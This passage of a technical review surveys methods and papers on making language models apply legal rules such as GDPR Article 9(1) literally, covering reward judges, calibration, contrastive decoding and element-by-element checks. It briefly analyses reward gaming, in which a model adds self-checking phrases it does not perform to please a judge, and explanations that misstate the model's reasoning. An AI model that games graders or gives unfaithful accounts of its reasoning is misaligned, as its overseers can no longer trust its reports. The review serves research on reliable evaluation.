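CALLM beat the version without the judge on all nine criteria. But that version had stopped training 5,000 steps earlier, so the judge may not account for all of the improvement. A fairer baseline would have trained for the same number of steps with only the other rewards.

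CALLM's lead over GPT-4o, now an old model, comes from one criterion, describing risks, on which CALLM scored 0.712 and GPT-4o 0.450. GPT-4o was slightly ahead on average across the other eight criteria, at 0.638 to 0.630.

Xu and colleagues also compared CALLM's explanations with GPT-4o's. CA-Judge gave CALLM's an average score of 0.74 and GPT-4o's 0.53, which is unsurprising because CALLM was trained to score well with that judge. Five volunteers, none of them compliance professionals, preferred CALLM's answers in 200 of 270 comparisons. Their preferences are better evidence that CALLM's explanations are easier to check against the rules, but they don't show that CALLM used the rules to reach its verdicts.

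### Cases written from the AI Act and the GDPR

*Safety Compliance* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2025) used no judge. Its model, Compliance Reasoner, decides whether a situation is "permitted" or "prohibited" under the GDPR or the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence.

They arranged each law as a tree, from chapters down to individual clauses. For every path through the tree, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote one prohibited case and one permitted case, which gave 1,684 cases for the AI Act and 1,012 for the GDPR. They used half the cases for training and half for testing.

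Training started with supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on explanations by DeepSeek-V3.1. The prompt for these explanations included the verdict and asked why it was right, so Qwen3-8B learned from justifications of a known answer. GRPO followed, with groups of five answers and this reward:

reward = format × (verdict + 1/9)

The format and the verdict are each scored 1 or 0. A correct answer in the right format gets a reward of about 1.11, a wrong answer in the right format gets 0.11, and a badly formatted answer gets 0. The content of the explanation doesn't affect the reward.

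| Model | AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 56.4% | 65.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 63.7% | 75.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 66.9% | 77.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 59.0% | 64.0% |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning added 3.2 points on the AI Act and 1.6 on the GDPR, or about 27 and 8 more correct cases. In the GDPR chapter that contains Article 9, the score went from 17 of 23 cases to 19 and then 21, but 23 cases are too few to tell us much. The paper's appendix reports a second experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, but the figures after reinforcement learning match the Qwen3-8B results in every chapter, probably because of a copying error, so the experiment can't count as a replication.

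DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the cases, yet the table shows that it gave the intended verdict on only 59% and 64% of them. Three doctoral students rated a sample and found that the cases fitted the law well, but a plausible case doesn't necessarily have a clear verdict. Some paths also end in articles that prohibit nothing, such as those about committees or entry into force, but the method still requires a prohibited case.

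If the facts often don't determine the verdict, a trained model may do better by learning how DeepSeek writes a permitted case. In the paper's example, German police use facial recognition to find a suspect, which a clause of the AI Act allows under certain conditions. The case also mentions bias testing, independent observers and deletion of unmatched data, none of which is in the clause. A model could answer "permitted" because of these reassuring details.

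It is also unclear whether Compliance Reasoner was given the text of the law during the test. The paper includes the prompts for writing cases and explanations, but not the evaluation prompt. If that prompt omitted the relevant clause, the score measures the model's recall of the law, which is a kind of domain prior.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

Both systems learned from fixed rules. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier in two sizes that takes a policy as input and reasons about it before labeling a text.

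OpenAI has disclosed little about how it trained gpt-oss-safeguard. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the models as an open version of an internal tool, Safety Reasoner. OpenAI began training that tool with reinforcement learning on policy-labelling tasks, rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts. The announcement doesn't give the number of policies or explain whether the same text appeared under policies that contradicted one another. The second detail matters most here, because without such contradictions a model can match the experts by learning what they usually dislike.

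OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) includes a test in which the model receives several policies at once. The model is credited for a text only if it labels that text correctly under every policy.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before this training | 32.5% |

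The measure is strict. If there were five policies and the model's errors were independent, 86% accuracy on each would give a score of about 47%. OpenAI doesn't report the number of policies, so the accuracy per policy is unknown.

Training raised the larger model's score by 13.8 points on this test, but by only 2.5 and 2.6 points on two ordinary moderation tests. Better recognition of harmful text would probably have raised the two moderation scores more, so the model seems to have become better at applying the policies it is given.

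OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model's reasoning makes it slow and expensive. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* adds that policies of 400 to 600 tokens seem to work best and that each additional policy slightly lowers accuracy. Article 9(1) fits within that length, but an article with all its exceptions and definitions may not.

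OpenAI later released ready-made policies for the same models in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). The policy on dangerous activities, which the user guide reproduces, lists several kinds of injury and then adds "other serious harm". That phrase makes the rule open, so a model's general sense of danger helps in applying it. A good result on such a policy would be weak evidence that a model can follow a closed list.

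### An independent test with exceptions

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,000 conversations and asked which rules each one violated. Every conversation came with three policies, the first of which had about 16 independent rules. The second added exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. The third had a similar structure but replaced the familiar concepts with fictional ones. The table shows how often a model found exactly the right set of violated rules.

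| Model | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Fictional concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The larger safeguard model nearly always failed when rules depended on one another. Its score rose from 2.0% to 42.3% when the researchers asked about one rule at a time and supplied the relevant context. The model could apply an exception reasonably well if someone else had worked out where it applied. The policies were also well over the recommended length, which probably lowered its scores.

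Results on the fictional policies are the hardest to interpret. These policies prevent a model from relying on what it knows about safety, but they are also longer and require it to learn new terms. Zhang and colleagues found that more reasoning helped GPT-5.5 most on these policies. This fits the earlier bank-account test, in which reasoning helped a model apply unfamiliar rules.

At the first level, models often matched a keyword and missed the rule's scope. They also commonly applied an exception because a single phrase fitted, even though the rest of the conversation ruled it out. A model would make the same mistake if it read "made public" and lifted the ban on a leaked diagnosis without checking who published it.

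### When the judge shares the prior

Suppose the judge in the GRPO example also treats financial data as covered by Article 9(1). It might score the four answers 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, in the order of the table. The rewards become 1.2, 1.3, 0.8 and 0.9, and the advantages +0.73, +1.21, −1.21 and −0.73. Training still favours the correct verdict, because matching the label adds 1 to the reward, but it now favours the reason about paying staff over the reason taken from the list.

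When all four verdicts are wrong, the label gives them the same reward, so the advantages depend only on the judge's scores and training reinforces the most persuasive argument for "covered". Xu and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that GRPO may reinforce poor patterns when every answer in a group is weak. Such groups are common when the model has a strong domain prior.

CA-Judge's prompt is meant to exclude outside knowledge by penalising external standards and forbidding new rules. But it also describes the judge as a senior auditor with over 20 years' experience and expert knowledge of the Act, which encourages it to draw on remembered knowledge. The researchers didn't test whether the judge's scores changed when the key rules did.

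*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (Han and Kim, 2026) had six inexpensive models judge support conversations under pairs of rules that meant the same thing. The models changed their verdicts in 11% to 15% of cases. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to apply a Korean rule that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". It correctly noted that the counsellor had summarised, but applied the rule backwards and returned "violated".

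Han and Kim also cite Bagaria and colleagues (2026), who reversed the meaning of grading criteria and found that a judge often kept its verdict. The negation tests revealed the same failure in compliance models.

Judges also differ in how literally they apply rules. When a client only hinted that an exception applied, the share of verdicts that followed the literal reading ranged from 43% to 92% across the six models. A developer who wants literal adherence could undermine it by choosing the wrong judge. Stronger judges may be more consistent, since Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict in at most 3.5% of the short constructed cases, but that doesn't show it applies rules literally.

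Before using a judge, a developer can have it score the same explanations under two versions of Article 9(1), the original and one with finances added to the list. The judge should rank "no listed item matches" above "finances are listed" under the original and below it under the edited version. If it doesn't, the developer shouldn't use it to provide the reward.

Where possible, it is better still to have a program determine the verdict. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) did something similar for AI agents that use software tools. It executed the agents' actions and recorded the outcomes to help decide whether each action broke the policy. A recorded outcome doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what ought to be forbidden, though someone still has to write the check correctly.

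### Explanations that cite the rule

Rewarding explanations may only teach a model to write explanations that look good. CA-Judge caps the score at 0.7 unless the explanation shows self-checking, and its prompt makes phrases like "Wait, let me check" mandatory. A model can add such a phrase without checking anything. The judge never receives the company's sentence, so it can't check whether the explanation describes that sentence accurately.

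One of the paper's success stories shows the danger that a correct answer can come with a partly false explanation. The software company Red Hat wrote that the nature of its business and supply chains "mitigates modern slavery risks". The correct label was "yes", and CALLM answered "yes" after going through the key rules, but its explanation wrongly claims that the sentence describes a past event. The version trained without the judge gave a shorter, less legal-sounding explanation. It answered "no", on the more sensible ground that the sentence gives no details.

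OpenAI took the opposite approach and put no direct training pressure on the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard. It wanted the reasoning to remain useful for understanding the model, and training a model to write approved reasoning could hide how it reached its verdict. As a result, OpenAI warns, the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the supplied policy, so an auditor can't take this kind of explanation as proof either.

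Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, asked seven open models to decide legal cases and name the authority they relied on, such as an article of the European Convention on Human Rights. The models named the right one in 67% to 100% of answers. But when the researchers asked about a different article or legal category on the same facts, the verdict changed in only 30% to 77% of cases.

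Some of those unchanged verdicts are legitimate, because a case can violate both articles or neither, but the models can still be compared. On one pair of articles, a model built for legal reasoning named the right article in 97% of answers and changed its verdict in 33%, the same rate as the general-purpose Qwen3-8B. Specialised training hadn't made its verdicts more sensitive to the article, although the researchers tested their own reproduction of the model, which may differ from the original.

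### Were these systems tested with altered rules?

Xu and colleagues trained CALLM on each criterion separately, so the key rules never changed within a training run, and a model could learn the verdicts without reading the rules. The UK and Canadian tests used new company reports but didn't compare verdicts on the same sentence under different rules. For Compliance Reasoner, Hu and colleagues kept the text of both laws fixed. Sadhu and colleagues didn't include either system in the deletion tests they ran in *Verdict Without the Rule*.

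The evidence for gpt-oss-safeguard is better but indirect. *SafePyramid* gives the same conversation different policies, and an added exception can reverse a verdict. However, its scores count correct sets of rules and don't show how often the model changed a verdict when it should have. Two image studies come closer to direct evidence, though neither involved a statute. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) tested classifiers on policies that were absent from their training. The benchmark by Song and colleagues, which reverses the policy while keeping the image, included SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B, which was apparently trained with reinforcement learning.

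The reward could also depend on altered rules. A developer could ask about the salary record twice, once with Article 9(1) as written and once with finances added to it, and give a reward only if both verdicts are right. A model that gives the same verdict both times never gets the reward, and one that guesses gets it a quarter of the time. The program needs only the two correct labels to score the verdicts, so no judge has to read the explanation.

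## Calibration, contrastive decoding and element-by-element checks

A company that rents a model often can't retrain it, but it can still change how it turns the model's scores into verdicts, or split one large question into several small ones and combine the answers with a program. Trying these methods first also shows which part of the problem requires training.

A company can measure over-inclusion as a bias in the scores. In the earlier log-odds example, the salary record scored 2.0 higher than the shoe size because of the domain prior, although Article 9(1) lists neither. The company can therefore also use scores for the near-miss test's comparison with neutral cases, whatever threshold it sets between "covered" and "not covered".

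### Honest confidence and a well-placed threshold

*Calibration* means adjusting a model's scores or thresholds so that its confidence and its rate of positive verdicts match the facts. For example, of the records that the model gives a 70% probability of being covered, 70% should be covered. The threshold is the probability above which the company treats a record as covered.

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for telling covered records from uncovered ones. If 40% of a company's records are covered and the model gives every record a probability of 40%, its calibration is perfect, but no threshold separates the two groups. Another model might give 99% to every covered record and 90% to all the others. It is severely overconfident, but a threshold of 95% classifies every record correctly.

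When confidence is honest, the best threshold depends only on what errors cost:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a diagnosis is four times as bad as asking for consent unnecessarily, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. This formula gives the wrong threshold when the model's confidence is poorly calibrated, so the company then has to try several thresholds on labelled cases to find a good one.

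Moving the threshold never changes the order of the records, though. Here are another invented model's scores for three of them:

| Record | On the list? | Score without the article | Score with the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | No | +3.0 | +0.5 |
| Insulin prescription | Yes (health) | +3.0 | +0.9 |
| A cold on Tuesday | Yes (health) | −1.5 | +0.2 |

With a threshold of 0, the model labels all three "covered", which is wrong for the salary. Raising the threshold to 0.7 corrects the salary, but the model then wrongly labels the cold "not covered". No threshold gets all three right, because the unlisted salary scores higher than the listed cold. A company should therefore check how often listed records score higher than unlisted ones before it adjusts anything. If they often don't, the model needs better scores, because a new threshold will only exchange one kind of error for another.

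### Subtracting the score of an empty input

The simplest correction removes a model's general preference for one answer. In *contextual calibration*, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), a developer replaces the input with a meaningless one, such as "N/A", and records how strongly the model prefers each answer. The developer then adjusts the scores so that every answer scores equally on the meaningless input. On a news classification test, this came close to the best adjustment of its kind. It also narrowed the performance gap between good and bad prompts.

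With two possible answers, the method subtracts the same number from every score. If "N/A" scores +0.6, the score for the salary falls to −0.1, the prescription to +0.3 and the cold to −0.4. This is equivalent to moving the threshold, and the cold is now misclassified. The score for "N/A" also can't measure a prior about finances, because "N/A" doesn't mention them.

*Batch Calibration* (2023) points out that a meaningless input isn't always neutral. When a model has to judge whether one text supports another and both texts are "N/A", it leans towards "yes" because they are identical. Closed lists have a similar problem. A record that contains only "N/A" matches nothing in Article 9(1), so the right verdict is "not covered". A model that correctly leans that way would look biased, and correcting for this apparent bias would push every other record towards "covered". Labelled examples of listed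 items and near misses are a safer basis for choosing a threshold.

### Comparing scores with and without the rule

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed a correction that varies from case to case. Their *context-aware decoding* runs the model twice, with and without the supplied text, and exaggerates the difference. For a verdict under Article 9(1), it works like this:

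adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with the article − a × score without it

The constant a sets the strength of the correction. With a = 0.5, the three records come out as follows:

| Record | Calculation | Adjusted score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 1.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 3.0 | −0.75 | Not covered (correct) |
| Insulin prescription | 1.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 3.0 | −0.15 | Not covered (wrong) |
| A cold on Tuesday | 1.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × (−1.5) | +1.05 | Covered (correct) |

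The method corrects the over-inclusive verdict and ranks the cold above the salary, which no single threshold could do. But it also overturns a correct verdict on the prescription.

Both results occur because the adjusted score is positive only if the score with the article is more than a / (1 + a) times the score without it. When a is 0.5, that fraction is one third, so the salary and the prescription each need a score above 1.0, while the cold needs only a score above −0.5. Each record therefore has its own threshold, which is higher the more strongly the model leans towards "covered" without the article. This helps when the lean is mistaken, but it also penalises the prescription, where the lean was right.

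A weaker correction, with a between 0.2 and about 0.43, would get all three records right, because the salary's verdict changes once a exceeds 0.2 and the prescription's changes once a exceeds about 0.43. The company needs labelled cases to find that range, and with more records there may be no value that gets them all right.

The method also has no effect when the article doesn't change the score, because the adjusted score then equals the original for any value of a.

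Shi and colleagues tested the method on models from 2021 to 2023. On questions whose passages contained a swapped name, LLaMA-30B gave the passage's answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with a = 1. Its success rate rose from 25.8% to 50.6% on instructions to give a proverb an unusual ending, such as finishing "Better late than" with "early". FLAN-T5, a model already tuned to follow instructions, improved much less on the swapped-name questions, from 73.0% to 77.1% in its larger version. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) notes that the second run doubles the computation.

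### Adaptive versions

The gains don't hold up well on models that already follow the passage. In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested each model on questions it had answered wrongly from memory, this time supplying a correct passage. The table shows how often the models gave exactly the right answer.

| Method | Llama3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama2-13B |
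|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 59.5% | 91.3% | 89.5% | 86.5% |
| Context-aware decoding, a = 1 | 21.8% | 70.5% | 25.8% | 66.0% |
| AdaCAD | 51.5% | 91.0% | 81.3% | 85.3% |
| Adaptive Regime Routing | 75.0% | 88.0% | 85.8% | 84.3% |

The fixed correction made every model worse, even though the passage was correct. Much of the decline came from answers that ended too early or ran on too long. Qwen shortened "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander", while Llama3 found the right answer and then kept copying from the passage. One-word verdicts would avoid most of these failures, but written explanations wouldn't.

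AdaCAD, an adaptive version, sets the weight *a* at each step according to how much the probabilities with and without the passage differ. This does less damage but can correct too little. For the invented salary record, *a* would be only about 0.1, too small to change the verdict from "covered".

Jiang and colleagues' own method, Adaptive Regime Routing, can also move the answer back towards what the model learned in training when the model's top probability is lower with the passage than without it. On questions where the learned answer was right and the passage wrong, this raised accuracy from 1–5% to 16–33%.

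That helps with facts but would be harmful for rules. The invented model is 95% sure that the salary is "covered" without the article and 62% sure with it. The method would treat this drop in confidence as a sign that the article is unreliable and raise the salary's score from +0.5 to about +0.8. A company shouldn't assume that a method for resolving conflicts between memory and text will favour the text.

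*SPARK* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains the adjustment instead of fixing it by formula. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged and uses reinforcement learning to train a small control for each layer, which turns the feed-forward output up or down as the model writes. On six reading-comprehension sets, this raised the average F1 score of Qwen3-1.7B from 56.0 to 67.0, but that of Qwen3-8B only from 75.1 to 75.9. The larger model did worse with each of three untrained interventions than when it was just given the passage with no intervention.

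Li and colleagues also tested their models on ConFiQA, the collection of altered facts described earlier. On its simplest part, Qwen3-8B gave the document's answer 27.2% of the time before training, 28.6% with the trained controls and 12.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. On the multi-step part, the trained controls raised the score from 21.3% to 30.3%. The reward favoured answers that matched a reference, so the method does not specifically train a model to respect the limits of a list.

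### Steering a large model with two small ones

Context-aware decoding depends on the model responding to the text at least a little, and some large models barely do. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, therefore take the correction from elsewhere. They fine-tune one small model to follow the supplied text and another to stick to its memory, then use the difference between them to adjust the large one:

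adjusted score = large model's score + a × (text-follower's score − memory-follower's score)

They tested this on two-option questions, where one option was the answer in the text and the other was the answer the large model had given from memory. Their sensitivity score is a kind of accuracy that gives more weight to harder conflicts, such as those about well-known subjects. These are the results on questions from MuSiQue:

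| Method | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 38.1 | 42.6 |
| Prompt instruction | 53.1 | 52.3 |
| Context-aware decoding | 37.0 | 67.7 |
| Two small models | 66.7 | 89.3 |

Context-aware decoding helped Qwen a lot and slightly hurt Llama, and the pattern was the same on a second set of questions. A company therefore can't assume that a setting that works for one model will work for another. A plain instruction, which takes almost no effort to try, helped both models.

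For Article 9(1), a developer could train the small models on contradictory versions of the article, rewarding one for following the list and the other for ignoring it. Their answers would differ on the salary but not on the prescription, so the correction would mostly leave the large model's answer about the prescription unchanged. This is an advantage over comparing scores with and without the article. But the small models must share the large model's vocabulary, and the developer needs access to the large model's scores, which many commercial services don't provide. Nobody appears to have tested the approach on rules.

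### When the scores themselves are unstable

All of these corrections depend on a case having a reasonably stable score. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win in 500 disputes drawn from real cases. All three sometimes changed their answer when asked the identical question again, even at the setting meant to make their output as predictable as possible.

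A model's verdict can also change with the wording of the question. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, gave 15 models 138 insurance scenarios and asked in nine ways whether the policy covered the loss. One version reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the customer was covered. Of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, only nine produced the same verdict under all nine wordings. Some of the questions contained confusing negations, but even without the four most disruptive wordings, verdicts were unanimous in only a third of cases.

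The researchers also compared the models with more than 1,300 people who had judged the same scenarios. GPT-4 came closest to the human judgments. Even with a threshold chosen using the human answers, which a company wouldn't have for new cases, it disagreed with the majority 17% of the time. Always answering "covered" would have been wrong 39% of the time. GPT-4's scores were therefore informative, but a better threshold couldn't correct the cases it ranked wrongly.

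One of GPT-4's errors was to read a term too broadly. A home insurance policy covered damage from a sudden "flow of water", and an artist's bathtub cracked and leaked paint. GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", while only 17% of people did.

Most of these models are small or old, and the researchers deliberately chose models with little training beyond the basics. They report that in a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly robust to changes in wording but still didn't match human judgments well. A model can give the same wrong answer consistently, so averaging its answers to a repeated question would remove only the random part of the error.

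### One question for each element

A company can also stop asking for the verdict altogether. A lawyer breaks the rule into its elements, the model answers a yes-or-no question about each, and a program combines the answers. von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, tested this on section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code, which prohibits incitement to hatred. In simplified form, the part used to illustrate the method is:

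punishable = (incites hatred OR calls for violent or arbitrary measures) AND suited to disturb the public peace AND (targets a protected group, a section of the population, or someone for belonging to one)

The test used 1,000 German social media posts, and two non-lawyers agreed on the labels for 868 of them. One comparison method asked the model only whether the post was punishable. The other put the statute, the definitions and the logical structure into one long prompt and told the model to work through the elements. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

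| Model | Direct question | Long prompt | Separate elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.35 / 0.89 | 0.49 / 0.69 | 0.86 / 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.37 / 0.91 | 0.34 / 0.99 | 0.83 / 0.84 |
| o1 | 0.34 / 1.00 | 0.36 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.28 / 1.00 | 0.37 / 0.93 | 0.48 / 0.91 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.34 / 0.95 | 0.37 / 0.94 | 0.75 / 0.50 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.33 / 0.97 | 0.29 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 0.14 |

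With a single prompt, the models found nearly all the punishable posts, but about two thirds of the posts they flagged were lawful. Many models flagged Holocaust denial, which German law punishes under section 130(3), although the task covered only section 130(1). This is the same error as in the salary case, since the models flagged posts that were bad and probably illegal instead of applying only the given provision.

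For the top three models in the table, asking separate questions more than doubled precision in most comparisons and kept recall between 0.82 and 0.89. The long prompt contained the same legal structure but didn't consistently improve results, so describing the elements to a model isn't enough. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) similarly prompts GPT-5.2 to match facts to each element and drop any provision with an unsupported element. With both prompts, the model can still write a verdict that contradicts its own findings, which can't happen if a program computes the verdict from them.

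The results are weaker for the other three models. DeepSeek V3 still flagged too many posts, and GPT-5 mini missed 86% of the punishable ones. Von Cossel concludes that the structure can't fully override a model's tendency to answer yes or no too often. On 102 posts labelled by an expert, GPT-4o's precision rose from 0.36 to 0.62, but only nine of those posts were punishable.

von Cossel works for the Rulemapping Group, which sells the method, and the experiments used its commercial software. Building the question tree took about three hours, followed by four or five more hours of refinement on some 50 other posts. The paper doesn't mention similar refinement of the long prompt, so the comparison may favour the tree.

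### Why a list of alternatives is harder

Some of the gain in precision also comes from requiring three yes answers instead of one. Under section 130(1), a post must meet three requirements, so the model wrongly flags a post only if it answers yes to all three. If a model recognises each requirement 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it finds 0.95³, or 86%, of the punishable posts. At 52% for each requirement, it finds only 14%, which is GPT-5 mini's result. Combining the requirements with AND is therefore much like raising the threshold on a single question. Von Cossel didn't compare the tree with a direct question at a stricter threshold, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better judgments about each requirement.

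Article 9(1), by contrast, covers a record if it matches any one of eight kinds of data, so the program combines the answers with OR. If the model has a 2% false-positive rate on each item and the errors are independent, the program wrongly marks 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%, of unlisted records as covered. At 5% per item, it wrongly marks about 34%. Checking each item separately therefore may not reduce over-inclusion when a rule lists alternatives.

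An element-by-element check should still help with the salary record, because the model is never asked whether the data is sensitive. To wrongly classify the salary as sensitive, it would have to answer that a salary reveals someone's health, religion or another listed item. It might still do that, for example by treating debt as a sign of poor "financial health", but the mistake would then appear next to a specific item, where a reviewer can find it.

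### Turning the rule into code

Having lawyers build every tree by hand is slow, so Kim, Kwack and colleagues' *Code-as-Auditor* (2026) uses GPT-5 to translate each provision into code. The code states when the provision applies, what compliance requires and how the provision affects others, which is how the system handles exceptions. GPT-5 then checks and revises the code up to ten times. For each case, the system breaks the conditions down into questions about who acted, what they did, when and where. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answers the questions, and the code uses the answers to determine which articles the case violates.

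The table compares this with asking Qwen2.5-7B directly. Kim and colleagues report recall and F1, and the approximate precision is calculated from those. PIPA is South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act.

| Law | Direct question: precision / recall | With code: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 0.30 / 0.96 | 0.98 / 0.85 |
| GDPR | 0.31 / 0.73 | 0.52 / 0.75 |
| PIPA | 0.18 / 0.88 | 0.42 / 0.80 |

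As with section 130(1), the direct question led to many false alarms, and the structure removed a large share of them without losing many violations. The PIPA results are the most realistic because they come from 406 decisions by the Korean regulator, but more than half of the violations the system reported there were wrong. GPT-5 had also summarised the decisions, which probably made the relevant facts easier to find than in a raw file.

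The structure helps a weak model far more than a strong one. On a test about US telemarketing rules, Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.6% alone and 92.0% with the code, while GPT-5 scored 90.7% without the code. On a test about US tax law, Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.3% alone and 82.7% with the code, while GPT-5 scored 78.8% without it. The differences between Qwen2.5-7B with the code and GPT-5 are about as large as the variation between runs. A company that can afford a strong model may therefore gain little accuracy from the code, although it would gain a record of how the system reached each verdict.

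When a model writes the code, its domain prior can introduce errors at that earlier stage. If GPT-5 misreads Article 9(1) as covering finances, it could add them to the checklist, and every later verdict would repeat the error. The checking step might not catch this because, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, it ensures well-formed code but doesn't guarantee that the code means the same as the law. Four extra rounds of checking lowered the F1 score by 12.7 points on the GDPR and 16.3 on PIPA. A lawyer should compare the generated list with the statute, which takes minutes for an article like 9(1) and is only needed once per amendment.

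### What is left for training

A company that uses a checked list of questions gets much of what contradictory training is meant to achieve. If the legislature adds finances to Article 9(1) or removes health, the company adds or deletes the corresponding question. Once the health question is gone, the model's belief that health data is sensitive has far less opportunity to affect the verdict. The program applies such changes here, whereas the earlier experiments had to test whether a model noticed them.

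The model still has to match records to items, and training can improve that. A developer could train the model on minimal pairs for a single question, such as whether a record reveals data about health. One pair might contrast a debt to a bank with a debt to a cancer clinic. Another might present the same record of a cold under two definitions of health. The developer could also use labelled cases to set a separate threshold for each item. These tasks are much narrower than learning to apply the whole article, and wrong answers show which items need more examples.

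Training matters more when nobody has time to prepare the questions. A software vendor whose customers paste in their own policies can't have a lawyer check a question tree for each one, and asking eight questions about every record costs more than asking one. A policy-conditioned classifier suits the vendor better, perhaps with the slower question-by-question method as a second check on the records it flags. Von Cossel suggests a similar combination for online posts, using a direct question to screen them and then checking the elements separately to confirm the result.

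The newest models may need less help with complicated rules. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on 11 construction insurance cases with several layers of exceptions. GPT-5.4 got all 11 right, GPT-5.3 got seven and GPT-4.1-mini got five. These results call for some caution because the test is very small and its scores have changed. An earlier version of the paper reported only seven for GPT-5.4, which a later run couldn't reproduce, and a fault in the test software once reduced GPT-5.3's score to three. Before paying for a question tree or training, a company should test a current model on its own near misses and check that its test software works.

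## When the literal text is the wrong target

Question trees, contradictory training sets and rewards computed from a list all assume that the text in the prompt is the rule that governs the case. When it isn't, a model that follows the text gives a wrong answer, and better training makes it do so more consistently. If the prompt contains an outdated article, a model with a strong prior may happen to answer correctly because it ignores that article and relies on its memory of the current one.

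### The version in force

Section 574b of the German Civil Code used to require tenants to object to a termination in writing, with a handwritten signature. Since 1 January 2025, an email has been enough. A tenant who emailed an objection on 20 February 2025 therefore objected validly, although the email would have been invalid under the section's previous text.

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) collects 312 questions of this kind from six German statutes. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 697 candidates from successive versions of the same provisions, and two senior law students and a lawyer discarded more than half. In 115 of the questions kept, the answer depends on an amendment made after November 2024, too late for the training data of the two models tested on them. The other 197 depend on an older version. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a drunk driver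 in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. This was unlawful at the time but would have been lawful after an amendment that August.

The table shows how often the models reached a fully correct outcome. It leaves out 84 of the older-version questions, which combine several provisions.

| Model | Answer depends on | No legal text | Web search | Text in force on the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
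| ChatGPT-5.1 | Recent amendment | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Recent amendment | 24% | 63% | 83% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Older version | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older version | 35% | 64% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Older version | 37% | 40% | 44% |

The scores without legal text overstate the models' ability, because many questions have only two possible answers. On the recent amendments, neither model gave any answer with fully correct reasoning. The prompt included instructions to rely only on the texts provided and to reply with a fixed refusal if the information was insufficient. With no text provided, refusing was arguably the right response, but ChatGPT-5.1 never refused, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 times out of 115.

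In the last column, a program read the date from the question and removed every version of the law that wasn't in force then. The model chose the relevant provisions from a table of contents and answered from their text. Another way of finding provisions worked about as well, but removing the date filter lowered accuracy substantially. Literal adherence is useful here because the program has already picked the version. Without the filter, a model that faithfully applied today's section on blood samples would misjudge the 2017 case.

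Web search is a poor substitute for the date filter. With web search, models scored 20 to 24 points higher on questions set after October 2014 than on earlier ones, probably because search engines favour current versions of the law. Newer models will have the 2025 amendments in their training data, but every model has a cutoff and will lack later amendments. A date filter can also fail, for instance when a transitional provision keeps the old version in force for some cases.

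### A statute without its case law

A text can be authentic and up to date but still incomplete. *Reasoning Over Recall*, a researcher's summary of an experiment, reports that GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were less accurate when given a statute without the court decisions that interpret it. On 239 LegalBench cases about hearsay, trademarks and personal jurisdiction (whether a court has power over a defendant), their accuracy was 87% from memory and 78% with the statute. The author calls this "statutory myopia".

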